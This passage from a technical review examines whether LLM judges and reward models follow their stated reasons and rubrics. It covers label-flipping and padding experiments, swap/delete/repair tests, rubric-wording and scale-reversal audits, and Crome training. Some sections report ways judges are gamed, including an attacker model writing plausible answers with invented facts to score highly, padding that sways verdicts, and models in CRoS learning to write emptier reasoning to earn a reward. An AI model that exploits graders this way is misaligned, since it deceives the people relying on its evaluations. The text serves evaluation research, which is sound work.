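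The ties are better evidence for locking, and comparing them doesn't involve asking anyone twice. Without labels, judges with criteria called 71% to 84% of the pairs ties, fewer than the human checkers did. With flipped labels, that fell to 7% to 21%. The labels hardly affected judges that locked their evidence first, which called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties without labels and 82% to 92% with flipped labels.

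Locking also limits changes by design, because the judge has to base its second verdict on notes it wrote before the reveal. This makes locking a sensible precaution against late information, but it doesn't show that the notes produced the first verdict. Even with locking, Gemma changed 22% of its verdicts. Only 7.7% of its verdicts under flipped labels had been preferences rather than ties, so the reveal must have turned many ties into preferences.

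In another experiment, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text. The share of verdicts favouring the padded summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with plain instructions, 9 to 14 with criteria, and at most 2 with locked evidence. Criteria thus seem to have made judges easier to sway. This may be because padding can pass for completeness, or because judges with criteria called many more ties to begin with, and padding can break a tie. The paper's main measure makes the gap look larger (0.35–0.70 against 0.90–0.97) because it records the fraction of all movement in verdicts that went towards the padded summary, not the total amount of movement.

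The paper also gives no confidence intervals and doesn't repeat the experiments with different random seeds. Tapwal and colleagues write that the criteria instructions require notes and scores, but the prompt they print asks only for a verdict and two to four sentences of explanation, so readers can't tell exactly what the judges in that condition did. When both summaries were the same text with different labels, judges called 97.6% to 98.7% of the pairs ties, so in these pairs the labels rarely decided the verdict.

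The figures for changes in the explanations are probably wrong. For verdicts that stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues report an average "drift" of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations written with and without labels. Their formula for drift is (1 − cosine similarity)/2, so the similarities would be −0.50 to −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be far more alike than that. If the researchers forgot to divide by two, the similarities would be 0.19 to 0.25, which is still low but possible.

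Tapwal and colleagues call their standard cue invariance. For verdicts, it means:

P(verdict, given the texts and the labels) = P(verdict, given the texts)

If a judge's reasons cite only the texts, this condition is necessary for them to be faithful, since otherwise something the judge didn't mention has changed the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't sufficient. A judge that always preferred the longer summary would meet it by ignoring every label, but could still say it chose for accuracy. A judge's verdicts can also be stable because it misses most changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts under edits that shouldn't matter, but only 0.319 for changing them under edits that should.

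### Changing the answers instead of the labels

A more direct test is to change what the rationale cites. Sun and colleagues tested generative reward models by making a small edit to one answer that changed an important issue, then checking whether the rationale's assessment of that issue changed too. On 1,000 edited pairs, their DeCert training raised the share of rationales that adapted to the edit from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen. Qwen's two starting figures add up to more than 100%, so some of its rationales apparently adapted to the edit and also repeated a false claim.

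This is good evidence that the rationales follow the answers. The two measures leave out the verdict, so they don't test whether the verdicts follow the rationales. Sun and colleagues accept that they haven't established faithfulness.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did measure the effect on the reward, but for scalar reward models, which give scores without reasons. They trained a separate language model to name behaviours that might explain why one answer scored higher, such as breaking a solution into steps. Another model added each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the lower score rose and the higher score fell.

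Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' reasons passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. If any change in the right direction counts, edits with no systematic effect would pass about a quarter of the time. The trained explainers did much better on an easier test, in which a language model saw only the stated behaviour and the two answers and had to tell which answer had scored higher. It did so in 82% to 92% of cases. A reason can therefore describe a real difference between two answers even if that difference didn't affect the score.

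A reason can also pass the test and still be a poor one. In one of their examples, the prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose answer is −1. The higher-scoring response gave 24 and the lower-scoring one gave 4. The explainer attributed the higher score to that response's step-by-step working. Adding steps to the other response raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the first lowered its score by 3.6. The explanation was faithful, and a developer who read it would learn that the reward model gives higher scores for worked steps even when they lead to the wrong answer.

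*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that explain their own answers. It compares how much each concept in a question affects the answer with how often the explanations mention that concept. For one medical question, the patient's living conditions and medical history had the largest effects on Claude's answer (0.38 or more), but its explanations frequently left them out. The explanations always mentioned the physical exam findings, which had very little effect (0.05).

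### A swap, delete and repair test

The following proposed design combines these methods to test a reward model trained with a rationale reward. The outcomes described are predictions.

Take the parcel notes. Answer A has 24 words and gives the house number and the hour, while answer B has 16 words and gives neither. The reward model writes "B leaves out the house number and the hour", adds a remark about tone, and prefers A. At least four accounts would fit this judgement:

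- Details, through the text: the model notices the missing details, writes them down, and bases its verdict on what it wrote.
- Details, directly: the missing details decide the verdict, and the text reports them without affecting it.
- Length, directly: the model prefers the longer note, and the text has no effect.
- Length, through the text: the model favours the longer note from the start, writes a suitable criticism of the other, and bases its verdict on that criticism.

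The experimenter then makes three kinds of change. In the swap, the experimenter keeps both notes the same but replaces the original rationale with a true one that favours B, such as "B is friendlier and quicker to read". The model supplies only the verdict. In the deletion, the experimenter removes the sentence about the house number and the hour and leaves the remark about tone.

For the repair, the experimenter edits the notes, and the model writes a new rationale and verdict. B becomes "Hi! Your parcel is here. Pick it up from number 12 at any time after six," which is still 16 words. A model that bases its verdict on the missing details should now be roughly undecided, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The experimenter therefore also removes the details from A, which becomes "Hello, I took in a parcel for you this morning. It is at our location, and you can collect it any time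 that suits." A still has 24 words.

| Change | Details, through the text | Details, directly | Length, directly | Length, through the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in a rationale for B | Moves towards B | Stays with A | Stays with A | Moves towards B |
| Delete the top reason | Weaker preference for A | No change | No change | Weaker preference for A |
| Repair B | About even | About even | Stays with A | Stays with A |
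| Repair B and move the defect to A | Switches to B | Switches to B | Stays with A | Stays with A |

The swap and the deletion show whether the written text affects the verdict, and the repairs show whether the missing details do. The stated reasons are faithful in both of the "details" columns, since the missing details determined the verdict in both. A swap test alone would get two of the four cases wrong, failing a model that judged by the details it cited without relying on its written text, and passing one whose text only transmitted a preference for length. Zaman and Srivastava's mediation result resembles the second of these, because the text transmitted an influence that wasn't stated in it.

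Deleting a reason may weaken the preference for A without reversing it, since the remaining reasons can still support A. The experimenter should therefore record the margin, log P(A) − log P(B), as well as the verdict. If deleting the top reason lowered P(A) from 0.90 to 0.75, the margin would fall from 2.20 to 1.10, but the verdict would stay the same.

The rationale must not include the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that when a judge reasons in text first, its final verdict only repeats a choice it has already made in that text. A sentence such as "so A is better" would make the verdict follow the text for a trivial reason, so the experimenter should remove it before either the swap or the deletion. The swapped rationale should also be true, because a good judge would check A and reject a false claim that it lacked a house number.

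Several controls would help to rule out other explanations:

- Ask for the verdict again with nothing changed, which measures ordinary instability.
- Paraphrase the original rationale, to see whether unfamiliar wording alone moves the verdict.
- Replace the deleted reason with a neutral sentence of the same length, and separately delete the remark about tone.
- Edit B without repairing it, for example to "Pick it up from our place at a time you like."
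- Present the notes in both orders.

The swapped rationale should also go exactly where the model would have written its own, because otherwise the test may measure obedience to the user. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of AI agents acting as judges, planted claims moved verdicts about half as much when placed among the judge's own earlier messages as when placed in the system prompt or a final user message.

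If the verdict stays with A after both repairs, the missing details didn't decide it, but length isn't necessarily the cause. Padding the original B, as in the background section, would test whether it is. With real data, the experimenter would repeat these tests on several hundred pairs, using a language model to make the edits and people to check a sample. On 400 pairs, a switching rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about five points. The most useful comparison is between two versions of the same reward model, one trained on verdicts alone and the other with a rationale reward. If the rationale reward makes the stated reasons more faithful, the second version should switch to B more often when the defect moves to A.

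*Why2Speak* uses such a test as a training reward in one experiment, where a correct decision earns a 30% bonus if the full reasoning leads to a different decision than a shortened version. But in *CRoS* (2026), models rewarded for changing their answers when part of the reasoning was missing learnt to write shorter, less informative reasoning, which left the answer closer to a guess and so easier to change. Rewards for reacting to inserted mistakes reduced exploration and self-correction. A reward model could similarly learn to pass the deletion test by basing every verdict on a single reason and never checking it, so developers should keep these tests for evaluation.

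## Testing whether a judge applies a rubric or reacts to its wording

A reward model may react to a rubric's wording instead of applying its meaning, even if its stated reasons are faithful. Experimenters test for this by changing the criterion, or changing whether the answer meets it, and checking whether the verdict changes. Most of the judges in these experiments are general-purpose language models, not reward models trained on human reasons.

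### Predicting verdicts without the answers

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how well a classifier could predict a judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone. They used HealthBench, for which clinicians wrote criteria for particular medical conversations, and ResearchRubrics, which has criteria for particular research questions. Small language models wrote the answers, and another, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged whether each answer met each criterion.

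On HealthBench, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on passes and on fails, so always giving the same prediction would score 50%. The classifier also beat chance on ResearchRubrics. The exact figures deserve some caution, because each of the 20 cross-validation results that Bagaria and colleagues report matches its counterpart from a separate test set to three decimal places. Two independent tests would almost never produce such matches.

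They conclude that a rubric's wording helps predict the verdict. Criteria that the judge marked as failed were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "should". But a perfect judge could produce the same pattern, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers to a medical question will recommend seeing a doctor, but few will give the correct starting dose of a second-choice drug. Similarly, a teacher can often predict, without reading any papers, which exam questions students will fail, even when the marking is fair.

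Bagaria and colleagues accept that difficulty could explain the association. Training the same classifier to predict clinicians' verdicts on the same answers could test this. If it predicted those just as well, the judge would not be the cause.

### Which criteria make a judge strict

An experiment with newer judges supports the explanation based on difficulty. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, built 12 artificial cloud-computing environments with known security problems, along with correct and flawed reports about them. A judge answered yes or no to each check in a rubric, and a report passed only if every answer was yes.

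Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 95.8% of the correct reports when it judged them with six handwritten checks per environment, but only 4.2% with twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected every flawed report under both rubrics. Using Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5 as the judge, or rewriting the checks as a paragraph, changed these figures by only a few points. Nearly all the generated checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as advice on disabling anonymous access. Anyone reading such a check could predict that most reports would fail it, and a judge applying it would be right to fail them.

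To find out which checks were responsible, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the checks, and the result is a failed report. Imagine adding the checks to the rubric in random order. The report fails as soon as the first check with a "no" arrives, and each such check is equally likely to come first. So if a report fails a set of checks F:

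share of each failed check = 1 / (number of checks in F)

Every other check gets 0. The share counts as credit for catching the flaw if the report is flawed, and as blame if the report is correct. In an invented example, a rubric for parcel notes has three checks: the note gives the house number, gives the hour, and offers to deliver the parcel.

| Note | Label | Failed checks | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
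| Gives the number and the hour | Correct | Delivery | Delivery: 1 of blame |
| Gives neither | Flawed | Number, hour, delivery | 1/3 of credit each |
| Gives the number and offers delivery, but no hour | Flawed | Hour | Hour: 1 of credit |

The delivery check has a blame of 1 and a credit of 1/3, and deleting it would let the correct note pass without letting through any flawed note that is now caught. The hour check must stay because no other check catches the third note. Deleting the number check would change no verdict here, but only because no note in the sample is missing only the number. Asgari and colleagues give the same warning about flaws that are rare in the labelled data.

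In a larger set with 36 correct reports, the first draft of a model-written rubric wrongly failed 34 of them, compared with 1 for the handwritten rubric. When Claude models reviewed and revised the rubrics, they mostly made them worse. Of the 186 checks the models deleted, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only 2 had contributed to failing a correct report. Opus's revisions of the handwritten rubric cut the share of correct reports that passed from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another.

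Shapley attribution takes the judge's answers as given, so a sensible check is also blamed when the judge misreads it. Changing the judge had only a small effect, which is less surprising because all three judges belong to one model family. The way the checks were presented also mattered more on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether answers were faithful to their sources. Sonnet passed 41.2% of the faithful answers with ten separate checks and 75.0% when the same checks formed one paragraph. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to the all-or-nothing rule, since a judge reading a paragraph can overlook one borderline failure.

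### Reversing the answer or the criterion

Difficulty can't explain a verdict that stays the same when the answer changes from meeting a criterion to violating it. Bagaria and colleagues had Mistral-7B write two answers for each of 500 HealthBench criteria, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. In a second experiment, they had Mistral-7B reverse the criteria for 1,000 conversations without changing the conversations or answers. They inspected the results by hand and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge both versions. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome.

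| Outcome | Answer reversed | Criterion reversed, answers by Gemma | Criterion reversed, answers by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reverses as intended | 37.7 | 16.8 | 32.2 |
| Verdict reverses the wrong way | 17.8 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Pass both times | 21.7 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Fail both times | 22.7 | 82.4 | 64.7 |

The first experiment gives the clearer evidence of a poor judge. Across all the rows, the judge passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so its verdicts matched the intended ones about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because Mistral-7B wrote answers that didn't do what the researchers asked, despite the inspection. Others may be random, because every model sampled at a temperature of 1.0 in the published settings, which makes its output vary from run to run.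 The researchers don't report repeating the same judgement for comparison.

The second experiment looks worse for the judge but is harder to interpret, because in nearly all the cases where the verdict didn't change, the answer failed both versions. Suppose a criterion says that a parcel note should ask the neighbour to come in the morning, and the reversed version says in the evening. A note that mentions no time meets neither criterion, so the judge is right to fail it on both. Only a strict negation, such as "the note does not ask the neighbour to come in the morning", must reverse every verdict. Passing an answer on both versions would usually be a contradiction, and the judge did so in only 0.8% and 3.1% of cases. The verdict changed in 16.8% and 32.2% of cases, but the experiment doesn't measure how often it should have changed.

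Bagaria and colleagues tested only one judge, a seven-billion-parameter model released in 2024, so their results can't support their claim that the problem is not a limitation of model capacity. Asgari and colleagues' judges reliably caught planted flaws with the handwritten checks, which suggests that stronger models track changes in an answer much better, at least when the facts are clear-cut.

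### Renumbering a scale

Reversing the scale avoids the ambiguity that reversing a criterion can create, because it leaves every criterion unchanged. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed "5 = excellent" to "1 = excellent" and renumbered the other levels to match. They converted each reversed score s back to the usual scale as 6 − s, or 11 − s on a ten-point scale. If a judge follows the meanings of the levels, its converted score should match the score it gave on the original scale.

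Judges don't always repeat their own scores even when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal rubric twice and calculated:

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

The tests covered seven judges on five benchmarks, for 35 combinations. The deficit was above zero in 34 of them and above two percentage points in 30. In 25 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval also excluded zero. The table gives results, in percent, for five judges on SummEval, a benchmark of summaries. The deficits are the published ones, so one differs slightly from what the rounded figures beside it would give.

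| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed runs agree | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1 | 65.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 80.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2 | 70.5 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6 | 77.9 | 2.7 |

Reversing the scale accounts for most of Gemma's disagreements between the normal and reversed runs, because Gemma almost always repeats its scores when the scale stays the same. GPT-5.4 disagrees with itself nearly as often without the reversal. Comparing only the normal and reversed runs misses this difference and makes the two models look equally robust. Correcting for disagreement between repeated runs on the same scale would also have made Bagaria and colleagues' results easier to interpret.

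Even the worst judge in the table mostly followed the meanings given to the numbers. A judge that kept its usual numbers regardless would agree with itself only when it gave a 3. The deficits look more like occasional slips back to a familiar scale than a failure to understand the rubric. The instructions could also explain part of the deficits. The printed prompts reserve the top number, 5 or 10, for answers with hardly any flaws, and a reversed prompt that kept this line would contradict its own scale.

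JudgeBench and RewardBench contain hundreds of pairs, but the agreement rates for OpenAI's API models are consistent with samples of only about 60 answers. These rates are therefore less certain than they would be if the models had been tested on every pair.

Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each answer in both directions and averaging the scores. Compared with one normal run, this raised accuracy in 17 of 21 tests on pairs of answers. But averaging any two runs reduces noise, so they also compared it with averaging two normal runs and with averaging two reversed runs. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of 20 settings. For Gemma on RewardBench, it beat two normal runs by 2.8 points but two reversed runs by only 0.2. Averaging the two directions makes a score less dependent on an arbitrary choice of direction, but there is little evidence that it makes the judge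 more accurate than other uses of the same computing time.

### When one criterion affects the verdict on another

A verdict on one criterion should also stay the same whatever other criteria appear in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes four tests of this:

- Judge a criterion alone, then with all the others.
- Judge it in a small set, then in a larger one.
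- Change the order of the criteria.
- Add criteria from unrelated conversations.

The judges were three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them alone or together with others, but only 36% of answers kept all their verdicts. These figures are compatible, because ten independent verdicts that each had an 88.7% chance of staying the same would all do so about 30% of the time. The changes are spread over many answers, and random variation can't account for most of them, since repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time.

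In one example, a model scored an answer about business ethics on whether it had reliable support. When this was the only criterion in the prompt, the model gave the answer 3 out of 5 because the concept was accurate but had no citation. With two other criteria in the prompt, the same model wrote that the answer gave no factual evidence at all and gave it a 2.

The order of criteria in a rubric also affects scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four, and a criterion's position in the list had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The effect is common but not necessarily large, since even a small shift can be significant in a big enough sample.

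The proposed remedy for interference trains a model to judge criteria together as it would judge them separately. It uses self-distillation, which means the model learns from a copy of itself:

1. The model judges an answer on all the criteria at once, writing an analysis and a verdict for each.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model reads each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its prompt and calculates a probability for every possible next token.
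3. Training moves the model's own probabilities for the analysis towards the copy's.

A second part of the loss keeps the verdicts and formatting close to what the copy would produce with all the criteria present. The researchers also shuffle the criteria during training and sometimes add irrelevant ones. This training raised Qwen3-8B's agreement between separate and joint verdicts from 77.4% to 91.4% on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, and from 81.9% to 87.4% on HealthBench. Qwen3-32B didn't improve on HealthBench.

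Consistency is useful only if the separate verdicts are good. On HealthBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it judged the criteria together (77.3%) than when it judged them separately (72.9%). After training, the agreement for joint verdicts fell to 73.1%. The researchers say that training preserved the quality of judgements, which is fair for the larger Qwen models but not for this one. They acknowledge that related criteria can sometimes provide helpful context.

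Interference may also matter less for newer judges. When Asgari and colleagues put the same check in a shorter or longer list, 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers changed, barely more than the 0% to 3.2% that changed when they reran the same rubric. Their task had clear facts to check, so judges of writing or advice might be less stable.

### Auditing a rubric as a measuring instrument

The same judge can be reliable with one rubric and easy to fool with another. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a judge and its rubric together as a measuring instrument and audits four properties: whether the criteria are well formed, whether scores are stable, whether they predict human preferences, and whether a bad answer can get a high score. It compared rubrics from six methods on four preference datasets, including HelpSteer3, and found that no method did best on all four properties.

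In one of the stability tests, a language model paraphrased each criterion five times, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 500 pairs of answers with each version. The average rank correlation between the results ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the method. A correlation of 1 would mean that the wording had no effect on the ranking. Ordinary instability probably explains part of the shortfall, because even with the wording unchanged, at least one of five verdicts differed from the majority on 14% to 38% of pairs.

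The exploitation test comes closest to measuring whether a judge reacts to a criterion's wording. An attacking model reads the criterion and writes an answer meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. For example, an answer about a shop's returns policy might sound helpful and factual but invent a 60-day limit when the real limit is 30 days. DeepSeek-V3 scores the answer, and a third model that doesn't know the score decides whether the answer is a genuine success or an exploit. The "Verified Fool Rate" is the share of attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and that the third model labels exploits.

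The exploit rate was 46.4% for the rubrics that Roy and colleagues' own method extracted from preference data. Editing the criteria, such as by listing things the judge must not reward or capping the score when an answer has a particular fault, reduced the rate to 36.0% and hardly changed agreement between judges. Heavier editing reduced it to 29.9% but made the judges agree less. The absolute rates are probably too high, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits in a sample. At that precision, 46.4% would fall to about 34%, not counting any exploits the model missed.

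A low rate doesn't guarantee a useful rubric. Auto-Rubric's rubrics had one of the lowest rates (29.7%), but a typical criterion applied to only 3% of prompts on the one dataset where Roy and colleagues measured this. Precise criteria can also be easier to exploit because an attacker can see exactly what to imitate.

Judges make similar mistakes without an attacker. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that passed a table row for including the market, study period and main conclusion, although the row lacked fields that the criterion required. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite error when it failed an answer that described the right software filter, because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure.

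### Training on answers that differ in one respect

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that changes the judge rather than editing the rubric. It trains the reward model on pairs of answers that isolate the features that should matter. Crome separates causal features, which determine an answer's quality, from spurious ones, such as length or formatting.

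In Crome, a language model lists the causal features for a question and rewrites an existing answer to make one of them better or worse. From parcel note A, it might produce a copy without the house number, and the reward model would learn to prefer the original. Such edits often change spurious features too. In this example, the copy is also shorter. Crome therefore adds pairs that place the two notes under an unrelated question, such as one about the boiling point of water, and labels them a tie. Training then penalises the reward model if it still prefers the longer note.

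For scalar reward models, with Δ as the difference between two scores and σ as the function that the Bradley-Terry model uses to turn it into a probability, the loss is:

loss = −Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum covers pairs with a better answer, and Δ is the better answer's score minus the other's. The second covers ties, and the researchers set its weight λ to 1. A tie contributes 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pulls them together. (The published formula has an extra minus sign before the second part, which would push them apart.)

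Crome, using Gemma-2-9B as a pairwise model, reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, another method that adds synthetic pairs. It also beat RRM on 21 of the 23 transformations in reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's prompts and answers in ways such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. But its accuracy dropped by 19.8% between the two benchmarks, not much less than RRM's 21.5%, so much of its advantage on reWordBench came from being more accurate on the original RewardBench. Crome did worse on both benchmarks when the ties were left out.

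Crome teaches a reward model to respond to changes in the answer, not in the rubric. The trained model receives no criteria and writes no reasons, and a language model, rather than people, lists the causal features. A developer could replace that list with atomic reasons from human annotators and create answer pairs by fixing or introducing one fault the annotators named. To teach the model to follow the criteria in its prompt, the developer would also need examples in which the criterion changes, or examples of bad rubrics like those C2 uses.

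### A wording test for rationale-trained models

The following protocol adapts these experiments to a reward model trained to match human reasons. It uses the criterion "The note states a location and a time for collection". The expected results are those for a judge that applies the criterion's meaning.

| Change | Example | Expected result | Tried on judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the criterion | "The note tells the neighbour where and when to collect the parcel" | Same verdicts | Yes |
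| Negate it | "The note does not state both a location and a time for collection" | Every verdict reverses | Partly |
| Shuffle the criteria | Put it last instead of first, and add an unrelated criterion | Same verdict on each criterion | Yes |
| Echo its words | "Your parcel is here. Please check the location and time for collection." | Fail | Partly |
| Meet it in other words | "It's at number 12. Come by after six." | Pass | Not as a controlled test |

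Paraphrasing the rubric is the most studied test. Roy and colleagues use it, as does *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares scores from five similarly worded rubrics. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), GPT-4o mini judged with original, paraphrased and reordered rubrics. Its scores were generally more stable when the researchers first converted the rubric into a fixed scoring specification. However, a paraphrase can accidentally change the rubric's meaning, which makes a good judge look unstable. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns of this risk in its own paraphrases, which no independent person or model had checked. Researchers should therefore confirm that each paraphrase would lead to the same verdict as the original.

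Bagaria and colleagues reversed criteria without separating strict negations from opposites, so the negation test has only partly been tried. An experiment that uses opposites should include only answers that take one side or the other. The nearest precedent for testing echoed words is Roy and colleagues' attacking model, but its answers could exploit any weakness in a criterion. An echo test would change only whether the answer repeats the criterion's terms.

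The tests have to be combined because a judge could pass some of them without applying the rubric. A judge that ignored the rubric and just rated the notes would give the same verdicts after paraphrasing and shuffling, but it would fail the negation test. A judge that rejected every note would pass the echo test, so the protocol also includes a note that meets the criterion without using its words.

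As in Kim and colleagues' audit, the experimenter should first run the unchanged prompt twice and compare the other results with that baseline. If a judge gave the same answer on 95% of 400 notes when the prompt was repeated unchanged and on 90% after a paraphrase, the drop would be about 2.7 standard errors, treating the two rates as independent, and so unlikely to be due to chance.

R-Align, RM-NLHF and the reward model trained on atomic reasons normally compare two answers without a rubric, so the experimenter would have to add a criterion to the prompt and ask which answer meets it better. In some pairs, the criterion should favour the answer that is worse overall, because otherwise a model could pass by ignoring the criterion, as on PrincipleBench. For example, the criterion "The note has a friendly tone" might favour parcel note B. A rationale-trained model might also fail only because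 it was never trained to use a rubric, so the experimenter should again compare it with a verdict-only version, which also lacks that training.
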